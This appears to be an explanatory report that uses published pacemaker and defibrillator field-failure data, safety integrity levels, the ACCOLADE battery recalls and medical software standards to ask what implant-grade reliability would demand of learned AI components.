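# Pacemaker-Grade Reliability and Machine Learning: What the Standard of Medical Implants Would Require of Safety-Critical AI

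## What a failure rate, an implant and a learned component are

An artificial pacemaker is a small battery-powered device that a doctor places under the skin below the collarbone to keep a patient's heart from beating too slowly. Komp (2024), in *From Text to Life*, dates the implantable version to 1958. Since then the pacemaker has become a standard example of technology that must not fail, and programmers mostly cite it to explain why their own work can be less reliable. In an interview with InfoQ about regulated software, Erez Kaminski recalled hearing development teams dismiss reliability work because "it's not like this is going into a pacemaker". What would it mean to hold a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from training on data) to the standard of a pacemaker?

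"Pacemaker-grade" is an informal phrase that no engineering standard seems to define. Standards that grade reliability use other labels. The working definition has four parts: a very low failure rate in use, behaviour specified well enough that an observer can recognise a failure, a safe degraded mode for when the main function is unfit, and surveillance over the device's whole life. The low failure rate gets most of the attention, but it depends on the specification, because nobody can count a device's failures without first agreeing on what counts as one.

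### How a pacemaker works

A conventional pacemaker consists of a generator and one or more leads. The generator is a sealed case that holds the battery, the circuitry and the firmware, which is software stored in the device itself. The leads are insulated wires that run from the generator through a vein into the heart and carry signals in both directions. (Leadless models, which PCNA, an association of cardiovascular nurses, describes as a development of the last several years, do without the wires.)

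The pacemaker repeats a loop of sensing, deciding and pacing. An electrode at the tip of the lead picks up the small voltage that accompanies a natural heartbeat. The firmware times the interval since the last beat and compares it with a limit that the physician has programmed, such as one second for a minimum of 60 beats a minute. If a natural beat arrives in time, the timer restarts and the generator does nothing. If the limit is reached first, the generator sends a brief electrical impulse down the lead and the heart muscle contracts. Real devices add refinements, such as pacing a second chamber or raising the rate during exercise, but these are also rules that people wrote down. Harvard Health Publishing's *What you should know about recalls of cardiac devices* gives the workload as about 100,000 heartbeats a day, or about 36 million a year.

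An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, or ICD, does the same work as a pacemaker and also delivers a strong shock when it detects a dangerously fast rhythm. This decision is much harder than checking whether a beat has come, because the ICD has to distinguish a lethal fast rhythm from the fast rhythm of someone exercising, and a mistake in either direction hurts the patient. A decision error is a wrong output from equipment that is working as built, such as an ICD shocking a harmless rhythm.

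### What a learned component is

A driverless car approaches a crossing at dusk as a man pushes a pram out from behind a parked van. Two parts of the car's software matter in the next second or so, and developers may have trained one or both instead of writing them by hand.

The first part is perception. A neural network takes a camera frame and outputs a box around part of the image with a label, "pedestrian", and a score, perhaps 0.93. Developers usually build such a network by supervised learning, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) illustrates with this same label. People mark up a large set of images with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, until the outputs closely match the labels. The second part is planning, which uses the estimated positions and speeds of everything nearby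 to select a path, such as braking, steering around an obstacle or carrying on. Developers can train a planner by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and learns a policy that maps observed situations to control actions. The brakes and the electronics that apply them are ordinary engineering.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, distinguishes machine learning from classical software by the source of its behaviour, which is data rather than instructions. An engineer reviewing a pacemaker can find the one-second limit in the code and check it against the requirement behind it. The pedestrian detector can't be checked this way because no line of its code says what a pedestrian is. If the detector misses the man with the pram,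 it has failed in the everyday sense, even though no part has broken and the program has computed exactly what its training led to.

The two fields also use the word "error" differently, which makes this worse. Delseny and colleagues warn that dependability engineers use it for something on the causal path to a failure, which they want to find and remove. In machine learning, an error is a distance between the function the algorithm has learned and the one its developers wanted, and every trained model has some. A machine learning developer would therefore take "the error is down to 1%" as good news, while a dependability engineer would take it as close to an admission that the work had not succeeded.

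### Reliability, safety and availability

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function, under stated conditions, for a stated time. Availability is the share of time that the system is in working order. The National Academies treat a system as safe when its risk, the combined frequency and severity of harm, is below the level that society tolerates. A system can have any one of these properties without the others, although the words are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech.

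A test rig that never breaks down during a week's run but then needs a week of servicing is reliable, but available only half the time. A computer that crashes every hour and restarts within a second is available 99.97% of the time, but is almost certain to fail on any given day. A system can also be safe without being reliable or available. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper on protecting particle accelerators, mentions the ratchet that keeps a lift from dropping when its cable breaks. A lift that jams on that ratchet every morning and waits until evening for a mechanic is safe, but it is unreliable and unavailable all day. A system can also be reliable but unsafe. An automatic braking system whose specification covers only other vehicles could run for years without departing from that specification and never brake for a pedestrian. The car industry has a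 separate standard, ISO 21448, for such hazards, where the equipment works as intended but the situation exceeds what it can do.

Much industrial machinery is safe when it is off, so safety engineers wire it to stop when it loses power. A pacemaker has no such safe state if the patient's heart produces no adequate rhythm of its own. For that patient, a pacemaker that stops pacing is the dangerous failure, so safety and availability are nearly the same requirement. A car on a motorway is between these two cases, because it can usually be made safe by stopping, but that takes several seconds and somewhere to stop.

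### Failure rates, demands and survival

The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. When only harmful failures matter, engineers count the dangerous ones separately and quote a dangerous failure rate. If λ stays constant over time, the chance of surviving any short interval Δt is about 1 − λΔt. Multiplying that chance over all the intervals up to time t gives the survival probability, the chance of no failure by then:

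R(t) = exp(−λt)

Suppose that 0.1% of the units of a hypothetical device fail in a year. A year has 8,766 hours, so λ = −ln(0.999) / 8,766, or about 1.14 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. At rates this low, simple division, 0.001 / 8,766, gives the same answer to three figures. Over ten years R is 0.990, so about one device in a hundred will have failed. The inverse of λ is nearly 8.8 million hours, or about a thousand years. This means that a thousand devices in use will produce roughly one failure a year, not that any one device will last a thousand years.

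The formula assumes a constant rate, which fits the middle of a device's life better than either end because manufacturing defects show up early and batteries run down late. A doctor who replaces the generator before its battery is exhausted also keeps the device in the period when the formula holds.

Some safety functions, such as airbags, do nothing for most of their lives and then have to work once. The natural measure for them is the probability of failure per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the function must act correctly to prevent harm. Multiplying this probability by the number of demands per hour gives the rate of dangerous failures per hour. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) uses this relation to set a target for a learned component, adapting a standard for safety-critical sensors. The component's probability P of a correct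 output must satisfy P > 1 − L/D, where L is the permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour. If L is 10⁻⁷ and D is 10, the component must get fewer than one demand in 100 million wrong.

### Random failures and systematic faults

Hardware breaks at unpredictable times, such as when a capacitor dries out or a lead fractures. Two units from the same production line will fail at different times, which is why a spare helps and why an engineer can estimate a circuit's reliability from the failure rates of its parts. A systematic fault lies in the design, the software or the training, and it recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur, so spares of the same design do not help.

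The standard illustration is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, which Carrone recounts. The rocket carried two identical units for measuring its position and motion, both running the same software taken over from the Ariane 4. A number in that software grew too large to convert to a 16-bit format, and both units shut down, one data cycle (72 milliseconds) apart. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme position. About 39 seconds into the flight sequence, the rocket began to break up. No hardware had failed before that. The redundancy worked as designed but gave no protection against a software fault that both units shared.

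A trained network seems able to have a meaningful failure rate, even though all software faults are systematic because software does not wear out. Carrone concludes that probabilistic methods are not valid for systematic faults, which would rule out such a rate, but this seems too strong. Suppose a detector always misses people who are carrying large mirrors. The fault is deterministic, so the frozen network will miss the person every time it is shown the same image. But the car meets people carrying mirrors at unpredictable moments. If it meets one every 50,000 hours of driving on average, someone counting failures from outside will see them arrive at random, at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the exponential formula will describe them about as well as it describes capacitor failures. Carrone partly concedes the point by adding that testing software to high confidence would take an impracticably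 long time, an objection that only makes sense if there is a rate for the testing to find.

But a rate obtained this way is easier to invalidate than a capacitor's. It depends on both the software and its operating conditions, so moving the cars to a district full of glaziers changes λ even if the code stays the same. Failures are also not independent across a fleet, because every car carries the same fault and one unusual day can trigger it in hundreds of them. An update replaces the old rate with an unknown one. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two copies, as one may with independent hardware, gives a wrong answer because the same input can trigger the same fault in both, as happened on Ariane 5.

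### The numbers that engineers ask for

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and industries from machinery to rail have derived their own standards from it. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Carrone reproduces the bands, and the hourly figures match those from Engineers Ireland, a professional body. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) gives the same upper limits. The column in years is calculated from the hourly rates.

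| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Years of continuous operation per dangerous failure | Probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11.4 to 114 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The hourly column applies to functions in continuous or frequent use, and the last column applies to functions that face no more than about one demand a year. The figures in the two columns differ by four orders of magnitude, which is very roughly the number of hours in a year. A function that faces one demand a year and fails one in 10,000 therefore produces about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The table stops at 10⁻⁹ because HSE, the British safety regulator, treats that as the lowest rate anyone can claim for a system in continuous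 use.

The invented device, with its failure rate of 0.1% a year, would fall in SIL 2 if every failure were dangerous. That is two levels below the top, though most people would call the rate excellent in an implant. Pacemaker makers certify their products under medical-device rules, not IEC 61508, so the bands serve only as a comparison here.

A SIL is a target. According to Carrone, nobody can show that a software system has met the hourly figures, and their main use is to set how rigorous the development process must be. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third edition. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* listing, the draft distinguishes more clearly between the level a function requires and the protection against systematic faults that its developers have achieved.

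The most famous failure rate comes from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, calls for each catastrophic failure condition to have an average probability "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. A catastrophic condition is one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours, so at that rate the expected number of occurrences of each condition over the life of the fleet is 0.09. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators wanted fewer than one accident per 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) from all aircraft systems together, assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and divided to get 10⁻⁹ for each condition.

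The FAA treats meeting the number as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence". It addresses mistakes in requirements, design and software through disciplined development, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. With narrow exceptions, it also requires that no single failure, however improbable, be able to cause a catastrophe. It counts any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure. If three copies of one neural network all missed the same obstacle, that would presumably count as a single failure.

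## How often pacemakers and implantable defibrillators fail

The SIL bands and the aviation figure are targets. Implants also have a field record, because the large makers publish reports on their devices' failures and total time in use after release. The record is good enough to calculate a failure rate per hour, but the makers compile it themselves, and the rate depends heavily on which events they count as failures.

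### How a maker counts failures

Boston Scientific's *Rhythm Management Product Performance Report* (2026) covers the company's pacemakers, defibrillators and leads. Abbott, a competitor, publishes a similar *Product Performance Report* (2025). Boston Scientific follows ISO 5841-2, an international standard for calculating the share of implanted devices still working after a given time.

Most devices leave the count for reasons other than malfunction. Patients die, and doctors replace working pacemakers with more capable models. Dividing failures by implants would ignore these departures, so the standard splits a device's life into intervals and treats each one separately. Suppose that 1,000 devices enter their third year, and that during the year 100 leave for unrelated reasons and 2 malfunction. The method assumes that the 100 departures were spread evenly across the year, so it counts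 each as half a device, which gives an effective sample size of 950. Of those, 948, or 99.79%, survived the year without malfunctioning. Multiplying this by the figures for the first two years gives the survival probability at the end of the third.

Boston Scientific draws two curves by this method. The first falls when a device leaves service because of normal battery depletion or a malfunction. The second, labelled "Malfunctions Only", falls only when the company's laboratory has examined a returned device and confirmed that it operated outside its specified limits while it was in the patient. A battery that runs down too early counts as a malfunction, but depletion can count as normal once the device has passed 75% of the life expected at its actual settings. If a doctor reports premature depletion but nobody returns the device, the second curve doesn't fall.

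The laboratory also sorts the malfunctions by whether they compromised therapy. A therapy-compromising malfunction wholly or partly impaired pacing or defibrillation, such as a sudden loss of battery voltage. Malfunctions that did not compromise therapy include faults in data storage and batteries that drain faster than they should, but slowly enough for a routine check-up to catch the problem.

Missing reports can make devices look more reliable in these curves than they are. If nobody tells the maker that a patient has died, the maker keeps counting that patient's pacemaker as a working device. Boston Scientific corrects for this by checking its patient list against US Social Security records. It also assumes that at least 10% of patients die each year and adds deaths when reports fall below that rate. At 10% a year, only 35% of patients are alive after ten years, so a maker that heard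 of no deaths would count almost three times as many devices in service as there were.

Some malfunctions also go unreported, as when a failed pacemaker is buried with the patient and never reaches the laboratory. Boston Scientific does not correct for these because nobody knows how many there are.

The figures for leads give some idea of how much the return rule matters, because for leads the standard also counts complications that doctors report a month or more after the implant, whether or not anyone returns the lead. For one defibrillator lead with 136,000 US implants, Boston Scientific lists 427 such complications and 25 confirmed malfunctions. This ratio of 17 to 1 suggests that reported complications can outnumber laboratory-confirmed malfunctions by more than ten to one. It is not an estimate of underreporting, because many complications are not the product's fault (a lead can slip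 out of position, for example).

### An hourly rate for one pacemaker family

One example is a family of dual-chamber pacemakers that Boston Scientific sells as the ACCOLADE, PROPONENT and ESSENTIO DR. Between US approval in April 2016 and 5 January 2026, the company registered 343,000 US implants and confirmed 2,477 malfunctions, of which 166 compromised therapy. Another 21,678 devices, nearly nine times the number that malfunctioned, went out of service because of normal battery depletion.

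Calculating a failure rate also requires the total time the devices were in use, which the company does not state directly. It does give an effective sample size for each year of service, for three separate groups of devices. Two of the groups are under an advisory, a letter in which the maker warns doctors of a known fault. If each device in a yearly sample counts as one year of use, adding the sample sizes gives the total time in device-years.

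| Group | US implants | Device-years | Malfunction-free at 5 years | Malfunction-free at about 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisory | 234,000 | 724,482 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Capacitor advisories, 2018 and 2021 | 42,000 | 200,304 | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Safety Mode advisory, 2024 | 64,000 | 308,207 | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Total | 340,000 | 1,232,993 | | |

The rest is division. The exposure is 1,232,993 × 8,766, or about 1.08 × 10¹⁰ hours. This gives:

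- therapy-compromising malfunctions: 166 / (1.08 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour
- all malfunctions: 2,477 / (1.08 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

In other words, the family had one therapy-compromising malfunction for every 7,400 years of use and one malfunction of any kind for every 500 years.

These rates are estimates from the published tables, not Boston Scientific's own figures. Some of their weaknesses are small. A device under two advisories could be counted in two groups, which would inflate the exposure, but the three groups add up to 340,000 implants and the rounded total is 343,000, so there can't be much overlap. The yearly samples might describe the end of each year instead of its average. If so, the true exposure is closer to 1.4 million device-years and the therapy-compromising rate is 1.35 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Chance variation in a count of 166 adds an uncertainty of about 15% in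 either direction.

Underreporting is a more serious weakness, and so is the fact that the manufacturer decides which malfunctions compromised therapy. No table can settle either, but it is possible to work out how wrong the count would have to be to matter. As a number, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ falls in the SIL 3 band, near the border with SIL 4. Pushing it down into SIL 2 would take more than six times as many therapy-compromising malfunctions as the laboratory confirmed. The rate for all malfunctions is already in SIL 2. (The comparison is only numerical, and a therapy-compromising malfunction is not quite the same thing as a dangerous failure. Many patients have a natural rhythm that will carry them for a while.)

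Older studies provide a rough check. In *Pacemaker and ICD Generator Malfunctions* (2006), William Maisel and colleagues reviewed the annual reports that manufacturers file with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Between 1990 and 2002, US doctors implanted 2.25 million pacemakers and removed 8,834 because of a confirmed malfunction. They removed almost as many ICDs for the same reason, 8,489, though they had implanted only about 416,000. In a companion study the same year, Maisel pooled three registries that did not depend on manufacturers' reports and found about 1.3 pacemaker malfunctions per 1,000 patient-years. The manufacturer's figure for the ACCOLADE DR family is 2.0. The definitions and device generations differ, but the manufacturer's count at least doesn't look suspiciously low beside the independent one.

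The estimate also leaves out the lead, and a patient needs both the device and the lead to work. About seven years after implant, 99.4% of units of one recent Boston Scientific single-chamber ICD were free of malfunctions, and 99.3% of defibrillator leads of one model were free of malfunctions and complications. If problems with the two are independent, about 1.3% of patients with that pair have had a problem with at least one, roughly double the 0.6% for the ICD alone.

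### What the average hides

A single rate for the whole family is misleading because the risk differs between groups of devices. About nine years after implant, one in a hundred of the devices under no advisory has malfunctioned, compared with nearly one in ten in the capacitor group. The Safety Mode group is in between, with 93.3% still free of malfunction at about ten years. A patient can't tell from the outside which group a pacemaker belongs to, but the maker can look up the serial number once it knows what to look for.

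The failure rate also changes as the devices age. In the Safety Mode group, so few devices malfunctioned in the first year that the survival figure rounds to 100.0%, which puts the rate below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. In the seventh year, survival fell from 97.6% to 96.2%, a rate of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, nearly thirty times higher. The exponential formula assumes a constant failure rate, so it describes these devices poorly, and extrapolating from the first two years of use would have greatly underestimated later failures.

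The maker defines the "no advisory" group in hindsight. When Boston Scientific finds a bad batch, it moves the batch into an advisory group, and the remaining devices look better. In March 2026 the company extended its newest advisory to every extended-life dual-chamber device in the ACCOLADE line. The performance report announcing this still lists 181,000 of those devices as non-advisory, because its tables use data from January. The 99.0% figure is therefore best read as the record of devices in which nobody had yet found a common fault.

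The capacitor failures show why so few malfunctions compromise therapy. Small amounts of hydrogen build up inside the sealed case and damage a capacitor, which then drains the battery early. This mechanism accounts for 2,591 of the family's 3,981 malfunctions worldwide, but Boston Scientific classes only 69 of those 2,591 as therapy-compromising. The company says doctors replaced more than 98% of the affected devices before the battery ran out, because routine yearly check-ups revealed the drain.

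A more extreme case is the EMBLEM, an ICD that sits under the skin with no wire inside the heart. Among 22,000 US implants under a safety advisory, only half were free of malfunctions after seven years, again mostly because a faulty capacitor drained the battery. But Boston Scientific projects the chance of life-threatening harm from the fault at about 1 in 110,000 over five years. The device beeps when its battery runs low and can still deliver therapy for at least 21 more days, which is usually enough time to arrange an operation.

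The rate of therapy-compromising malfunctions is low because the device usually deteriorates slowly, an alarm detects the deterioration, and a clinic acts on the alarm. The same pacemaker presumably has a higher rate in a patient who skips check-ups. The figure of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ therefore depends on a system of maintenance that another technology held to the same target may not have.

### Defibrillators and the question of software

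The largest recent count, *Reliability and longevity of implantable defibrillators* (Hauser, Casey and colleagues, 2021), combined the 2019 performance reports of four makers. It covered 1,149,803 defibrillators implanted in the United States between 2010 and 2019, including models that also coordinate the heart's two lower chambers. The makers had confirmed 6,808 malfunctions, of which 1,537 compromised therapy. Those 1,537 amount to 0.13% of the devices, nearly three times the share in the ACCOLADE DR family, although the two groups were not in use for the same length of time.

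The differences between makers were larger. Abbott and Medtronic each supplied a little over a third of the devices, but Abbott had 4,045 malfunctions and Medtronic had 338. Abbott's malfunction rate per implanted device was more than twelve times Medtronic's. Most of the gap came from one battery fault, in which clusters of lithium formed and short-circuited the battery. These batteries could run down quickly, and a quarter of Abbott's battery failures compromised therapy. The main fault in Boston Scientific's devices, a weak capacitor, caused 1,972 malfunctions, but under 1% of those compromised therapy.

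Abbott warned doctors about the lithium clusters in October 2016, in an advisory that reported two deaths. Hauser and colleagues plotted battery failures from earlier years' published reports and found that Abbott's numbers had clearly diverged from Medtronic's by 2015. On their reading, anyone who had compared the two makers' public tables could have seen the problem about a year before the warning, but apparently nobody was making the comparison.

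The causes of the 1,537 therapy-compromising malfunctions are the most relevant part of the study for a report on software:

| Cause | Malfunctions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 890 | 57.9% |
| Electronics | 425 | 27.7% |
| Other, with no common pattern | 167 | 10.9% |
| Mechanical | 45 | 2.9% |
| Software | 10 | 0.7% |

Ten cases in more than a million devices is a very low rate. The ACCOLADE DR pacemakers have a similar record. Boston Scientific attributes 102 of their malfunctions worldwide to software. All were memory errors, and none compromised therapy.

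Recall data contrast with the findings of Hauser and colleagues. Chen (2026), a consultant's analysis of FDA records, counts 451 enforcement actions on pacemakers and ICDs. Of these, 188 were Class I, the FDA's most serious category, in which the two leading faults were software and abnormal electrical readings from leads. This analysis is a much weaker source than a peer-reviewed study, but the contrast is too large for careless counting to explain.

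Both can be right, because a malfunction happens to one device, while a recall applies to a whole model and can be issued before the fault has harmed anyone. Suppose a timing bug in 300,000 pacemakers has caused two malfunctions, and a capacitor has failed separately in 1,000 of them. If the maker recalls the model once for each fault, software accounts for half of the recalls but only 0.2% of the malfunctions. A systematic fault should produce this pattern, since the maker has to correct every copy.

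Repair widens the gap further, because the performance reports count only devices that left service and went through the laboratory. A doctor can usually correct a software fault in the clinic by loading new firmware while the device stays in the patient, so the fault may never appear in the reports. A faulty capacitor can't be repaired through the skin, so the patient needs an operation to remove the device, which the laboratory can then examine.

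The definition of a malfunction also excludes decision errors, because a device that makes one is operating within its limits and the laboratory finds no fault. Decision errors are the failures that matter most in a learned component, so the ten software malfunctions are weak evidence about how well a neural network would perform in the same role.

Software also prevents some of the harm from hardware faults. In 2014 Boston Scientific improved the low-voltage alert on an older line of defibrillators with faulty capacitors. It estimates that about 2.2% of the malfunctions after this change compromised therapy. In the next line of defibrillators, the share was about 0.3%. The tables classify these events as electrical malfunctions and don't show that software detected them.

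### The ACCOLADE recalls

The Safety Mode advisory concerns a hardware fault in the battery, a fallback mode that harmed some of the patients it was meant to protect, and a software fix that itself had to be corrected. The FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific and Potential Need for Early Device Replacement* (2024) traces the fault to how the battery's cathode was manufactured in some ACCOLADE devices. The fault raises the battery's internal resistance, or impedance.

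A battery with high impedance can run a pacemaker for years without any sign of trouble, because pacing needs very little current. Radio communication needs more, so when a clinic's programmer or a home monitor contacts the device, the voltage that reaches the circuits drops. If the voltage falls below a minimum, the pacemaker resets itself, and after three resets within 48 hours it enters Safety Mode. Boston Scientific had described these resets and the switch to Safety Mode in a 2021 advisory on an older line, the INGENIO, whose extended-life batteries also developed high impedance.

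Safety Mode is a fallback mode that keeps pacing at fixed settings when the main system seems unfit. Nobody can adjust the settings and the device does not return to normal, so the patient needs a new pacemaker. Many patients can wait for the operation without harm. People whose own heart rhythm is inadequate are in danger, because a pacemaker in Safety Mode can register electrical signals from nearby muscles as heartbeats and withhold pacing. The fixed settings can also stimulate other muscles or worsen heart failure. The worst outcome Boston Scientific reports is a life-threatening loss of pacing.

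The INGENIO record also shows how much an estimate of harm can change as devices age. In June 2021 Boston Scientific put the chance of life-threatening harm at less than 1 in 15,000 over a device's lifetime. By November 2023 it had more data from older devices, including 15 reports of pauses in pacing, some as long as about 20 seconds, and three deaths. The new estimate was 1 in 769 at eleven years, almost twenty times higher. The first estimate was far too optimistic even though the company was doing what surveillance requires.

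The ACCOLADE recall followed in December 2024, at first for a subset of devices, and the FDA classified it as Class I. The agency asked doctors to watch for Safety Mode and to consider early replacement for patients who depended heavily on pacing. It did not recommend replacing every affected pacemaker, since each operation carries risk. It also noted that only an office visit or remote monitoring can reveal that a device has entered Safety Mode. A patient with neither might not find out until symptoms appeared.

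The company may have had earlier warnings. Law Street Media's *The Deadly Tick-Tock of a Pacemaker Recall* relays a *New York Times* investigation of March 2026, based on internal records and government inspection documents, which found that factory tests had for years turned up batteries that failed unexpectedly. If this is right, signs of the fault appeared inside the company before outsiders could see it in the field record.

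In August 2025, Boston Scientific released a firmware update that periodically measures the battery's impedance and raises an alert if it is high. If the impedance keeps rising, the firmware switches off the long-range radio link, which removes the surge of current that could trigger Safety Mode while the patient is away from a clinic. This is a sensible design because it gives up a convenience to protect pacing.

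The FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, its notice on the 2026 recall, lists faults in the update itself. The firmware did not switch off the radio link completely, so in some situations the radio could still wake up and draw current. A nearby magnet could spoil the impedance test, and some patients lost their radio link even though their battery was fine. Boston Scientific's own investigation found a third fault, which could leave the battery reading stuck, but no one had reported it in a patient. The company wrote to doctors about the unintended behaviours in September 2025. It maintained that sensing and pacing were unaffected and that the update's benefits outweighed its risks, which is probably true given what it was preventing.

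A second update followed on 19 March 2026, and Boston Scientific and the FDA say it corrects all three faults. The FDA recall record lists 685,776 units worldwide. Boston Scientific expects the impedance test to lead to early replacement of 7.6% of the extended-life dual-chamber pacemakers and the related models that pace both lower chambers. The FDA adds that the alert may be oversensitive, so some patients could have an unnecessary operation. It also says that a clinic's own equipment can still trigger Safety Mode in certain older devices. The company is working on a further update to refine the test. It has also published a second edition of its *Product Performance Report* (2026), with data through 14 July, so the counts from the first edition are somewhat out of date.

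By 18 March 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries in connection with the battery problem, according to the FDA. The company says that three of the patients fainted after their pacemakers entered Safety Mode, went to hospital and later died, and that the fourth died after the replacement operation.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the performance tables. Boston Scientific lists 658 malfunctions worldwide under the Safety Mode advisory for the ACCOLADE DR family and classes 617 of them as not compromising therapy. Including the other ACCOLADE models and the high-impedance cases outside the advisory, the total is about 1,700 malfunctions, of which 91 compromised therapy. There are therefore more serious injuries than confirmed malfunctions, and 28 times as many serious injuries as malfunctions that the company classes as compromising therapy.

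The definitions probably explain most of this. Boston Scientific puts a malfunction in the milder group if critical pacing remains available, as it does in Safety Mode. But US rules on injury reports count an injury as serious if the patient needs surgery to prevent lasting harm. The company says early replacement is the most common outcome, so many of the 2,557 injuries were probably replacement operations rather than collapses. An injury report also doesn't require that anyone return the device or that a laboratory confirm the fault.

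The hourly failure rate depends on which malfunctions count as therapy-compromising. If all 617 of the milder Safety Mode cases counted, the DR family's worldwide total would rise from 302 to 919. If the US cases rose in the same proportion, the rate would go from 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to about 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Reclassification alone would triple the estimate, though it would still be within the SIL 3 band. The maker's classification seems fair for a patient with a good underlying rhythm, but a fallback mode that sometimes withholds pacing is a dangerous failure for someone who depends on every paced beat.

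## What is demanded of consumer software, implants and learned components

Implant makers have to follow their devices after sale, investigate failures and report serious harm, which is why failure counts exist for the ACCOLADE pacemakers. Phone app developers have no such duties. Developers of neural networks that read heart scans have some of them, and developers of networks that help to steer cars have a different set. The table compares the three regimes on five points.

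| | Consumer software | Implants | Learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines a failure | The seller, by contract | The maker, within rules that regulators enforce | The developer, mostly through labelled examples |
| Evidence before release | Whatever the seller chooses | Clinical data, risk analysis and development records | Test results set against an older product's, or a structured safety argument |
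| Numerical target | Often 99.9% availability | None for software | No general one |
| Updates | The seller releases them at will | The regulator reviews significant changes | The regulator reviews changes singly or approves a plan in advance |
| Who bears the loss | Mostly the user | Often the patient | Largely unsettled |

Medical devices allow the most direct comparison because the US FDA regulates both pacemakers and diagnostic neural networks under the same law.

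### What 99.9% availability promises

Most consumer software comes with no promise about failure. The MIT licence, one of the most common in open-source software, offers the program "as is" and without warranty, and commercial licences contain similar terms. Providers of paid online services usually sign a service-level agreement, in which they promise that the service will be available for a stated share of each month, commonly 99.9%, and that they will refund part of the fee if it isn't.

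A service that is down 0.1% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year, but that total can result from very different failure rates. A single 8.8-hour outage each year is a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. If the same downtime comes as one-second outages, there are nearly 32,000 a year, or 3.6 per hour.

A pacemaker that skipped 0.1% of its beats one at a time would skip about 100 of the day's 100,000, and the patient might not notice. If it instead stopped once a year for 8.8 hours, which is also 0.1% of the time, a patient with no heart rhythm of their own would die.

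The provider also decides what counts as downtime. These agreements typically exclude planned maintenance, and they count a service as available when it responds, whether or not the response is correct. A pedestrian detector that returned a result for every camera frame on time would have 100% availability even if it missed every pedestrian.

### The rules for implant software

US law sorts medical devices into Classes I, II and III by risk, and pacemakers are in Class III. A Class III device generally needs premarket approval, for which its maker has to develop clinical evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA approves such a device if it finds a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, which means weighing the probable benefit to patients against the probable harm. The FDA can approve a pacemaker with a small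 known risk of battery failure because leaving the heart untreated is more dangerous.

The software inside the device has its own standard, IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which also publishes IEC 61508. The current text, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), combines a 2006 standard with one amendment. To comply, developers must plan the work, write down requirements, design the software, verify its parts, and integrate and test the whole. After release, they must control changes and investigate problems. An auditor then inspects the resulting documents. The definition of compliance includes no failure rate, and the standard does not cover validation or final release of the device.

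The IEC standard defines an "anomaly" broadly, as any condition that departs from the requirements, the design documents or a standard, "or from someone's perceptions or experiences". An alarm that a nurse finds misleading is therefore an anomaly, even if it works exactly as specified. The manufacturer's laboratory counts described earlier use a much narrower definition of a defect, under which a defibrillator that shocks a harmless rhythm has not malfunctioned.

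The software's safety class determines how much work its developers have to do. Under IEC's 2015 amendment, software is in class C if it can contribute to an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury, and in class B if the worst possible harm is a lesser injury. Class A is for software that creates no unacceptable risk. The manufacturer assigns the class after accounting for any protection outside the software. *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (Fu, 2011) mentions infusion pumps that read a keypress for 20 mL as 200 mL, which led to injuries and deaths. Software that can do this belongs in class C. If the manufacturer adds an independent circuit that stops the pump above a safe dose, it may be able to move the software to a lower class.

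External protection can also be a healthcare procedure. Suppose a neural network marks suspicious areas on scans and a radiologist still reads every scan in full. The manufacturer could argue that the radiologist controls the risk, and so place the network in a lower class than if it worked alone. That argument depends on the radiologist's attention, which may decline after a few months of working with a network that is usually right.

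A safety class reflects how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, quotes the standard's rule that "the probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1", and adds that the rule applies only to choosing the class, which manufacturers tend to overlook. In IEC 61508, by contrast, each safety integrity level has a range of failure rates attached.

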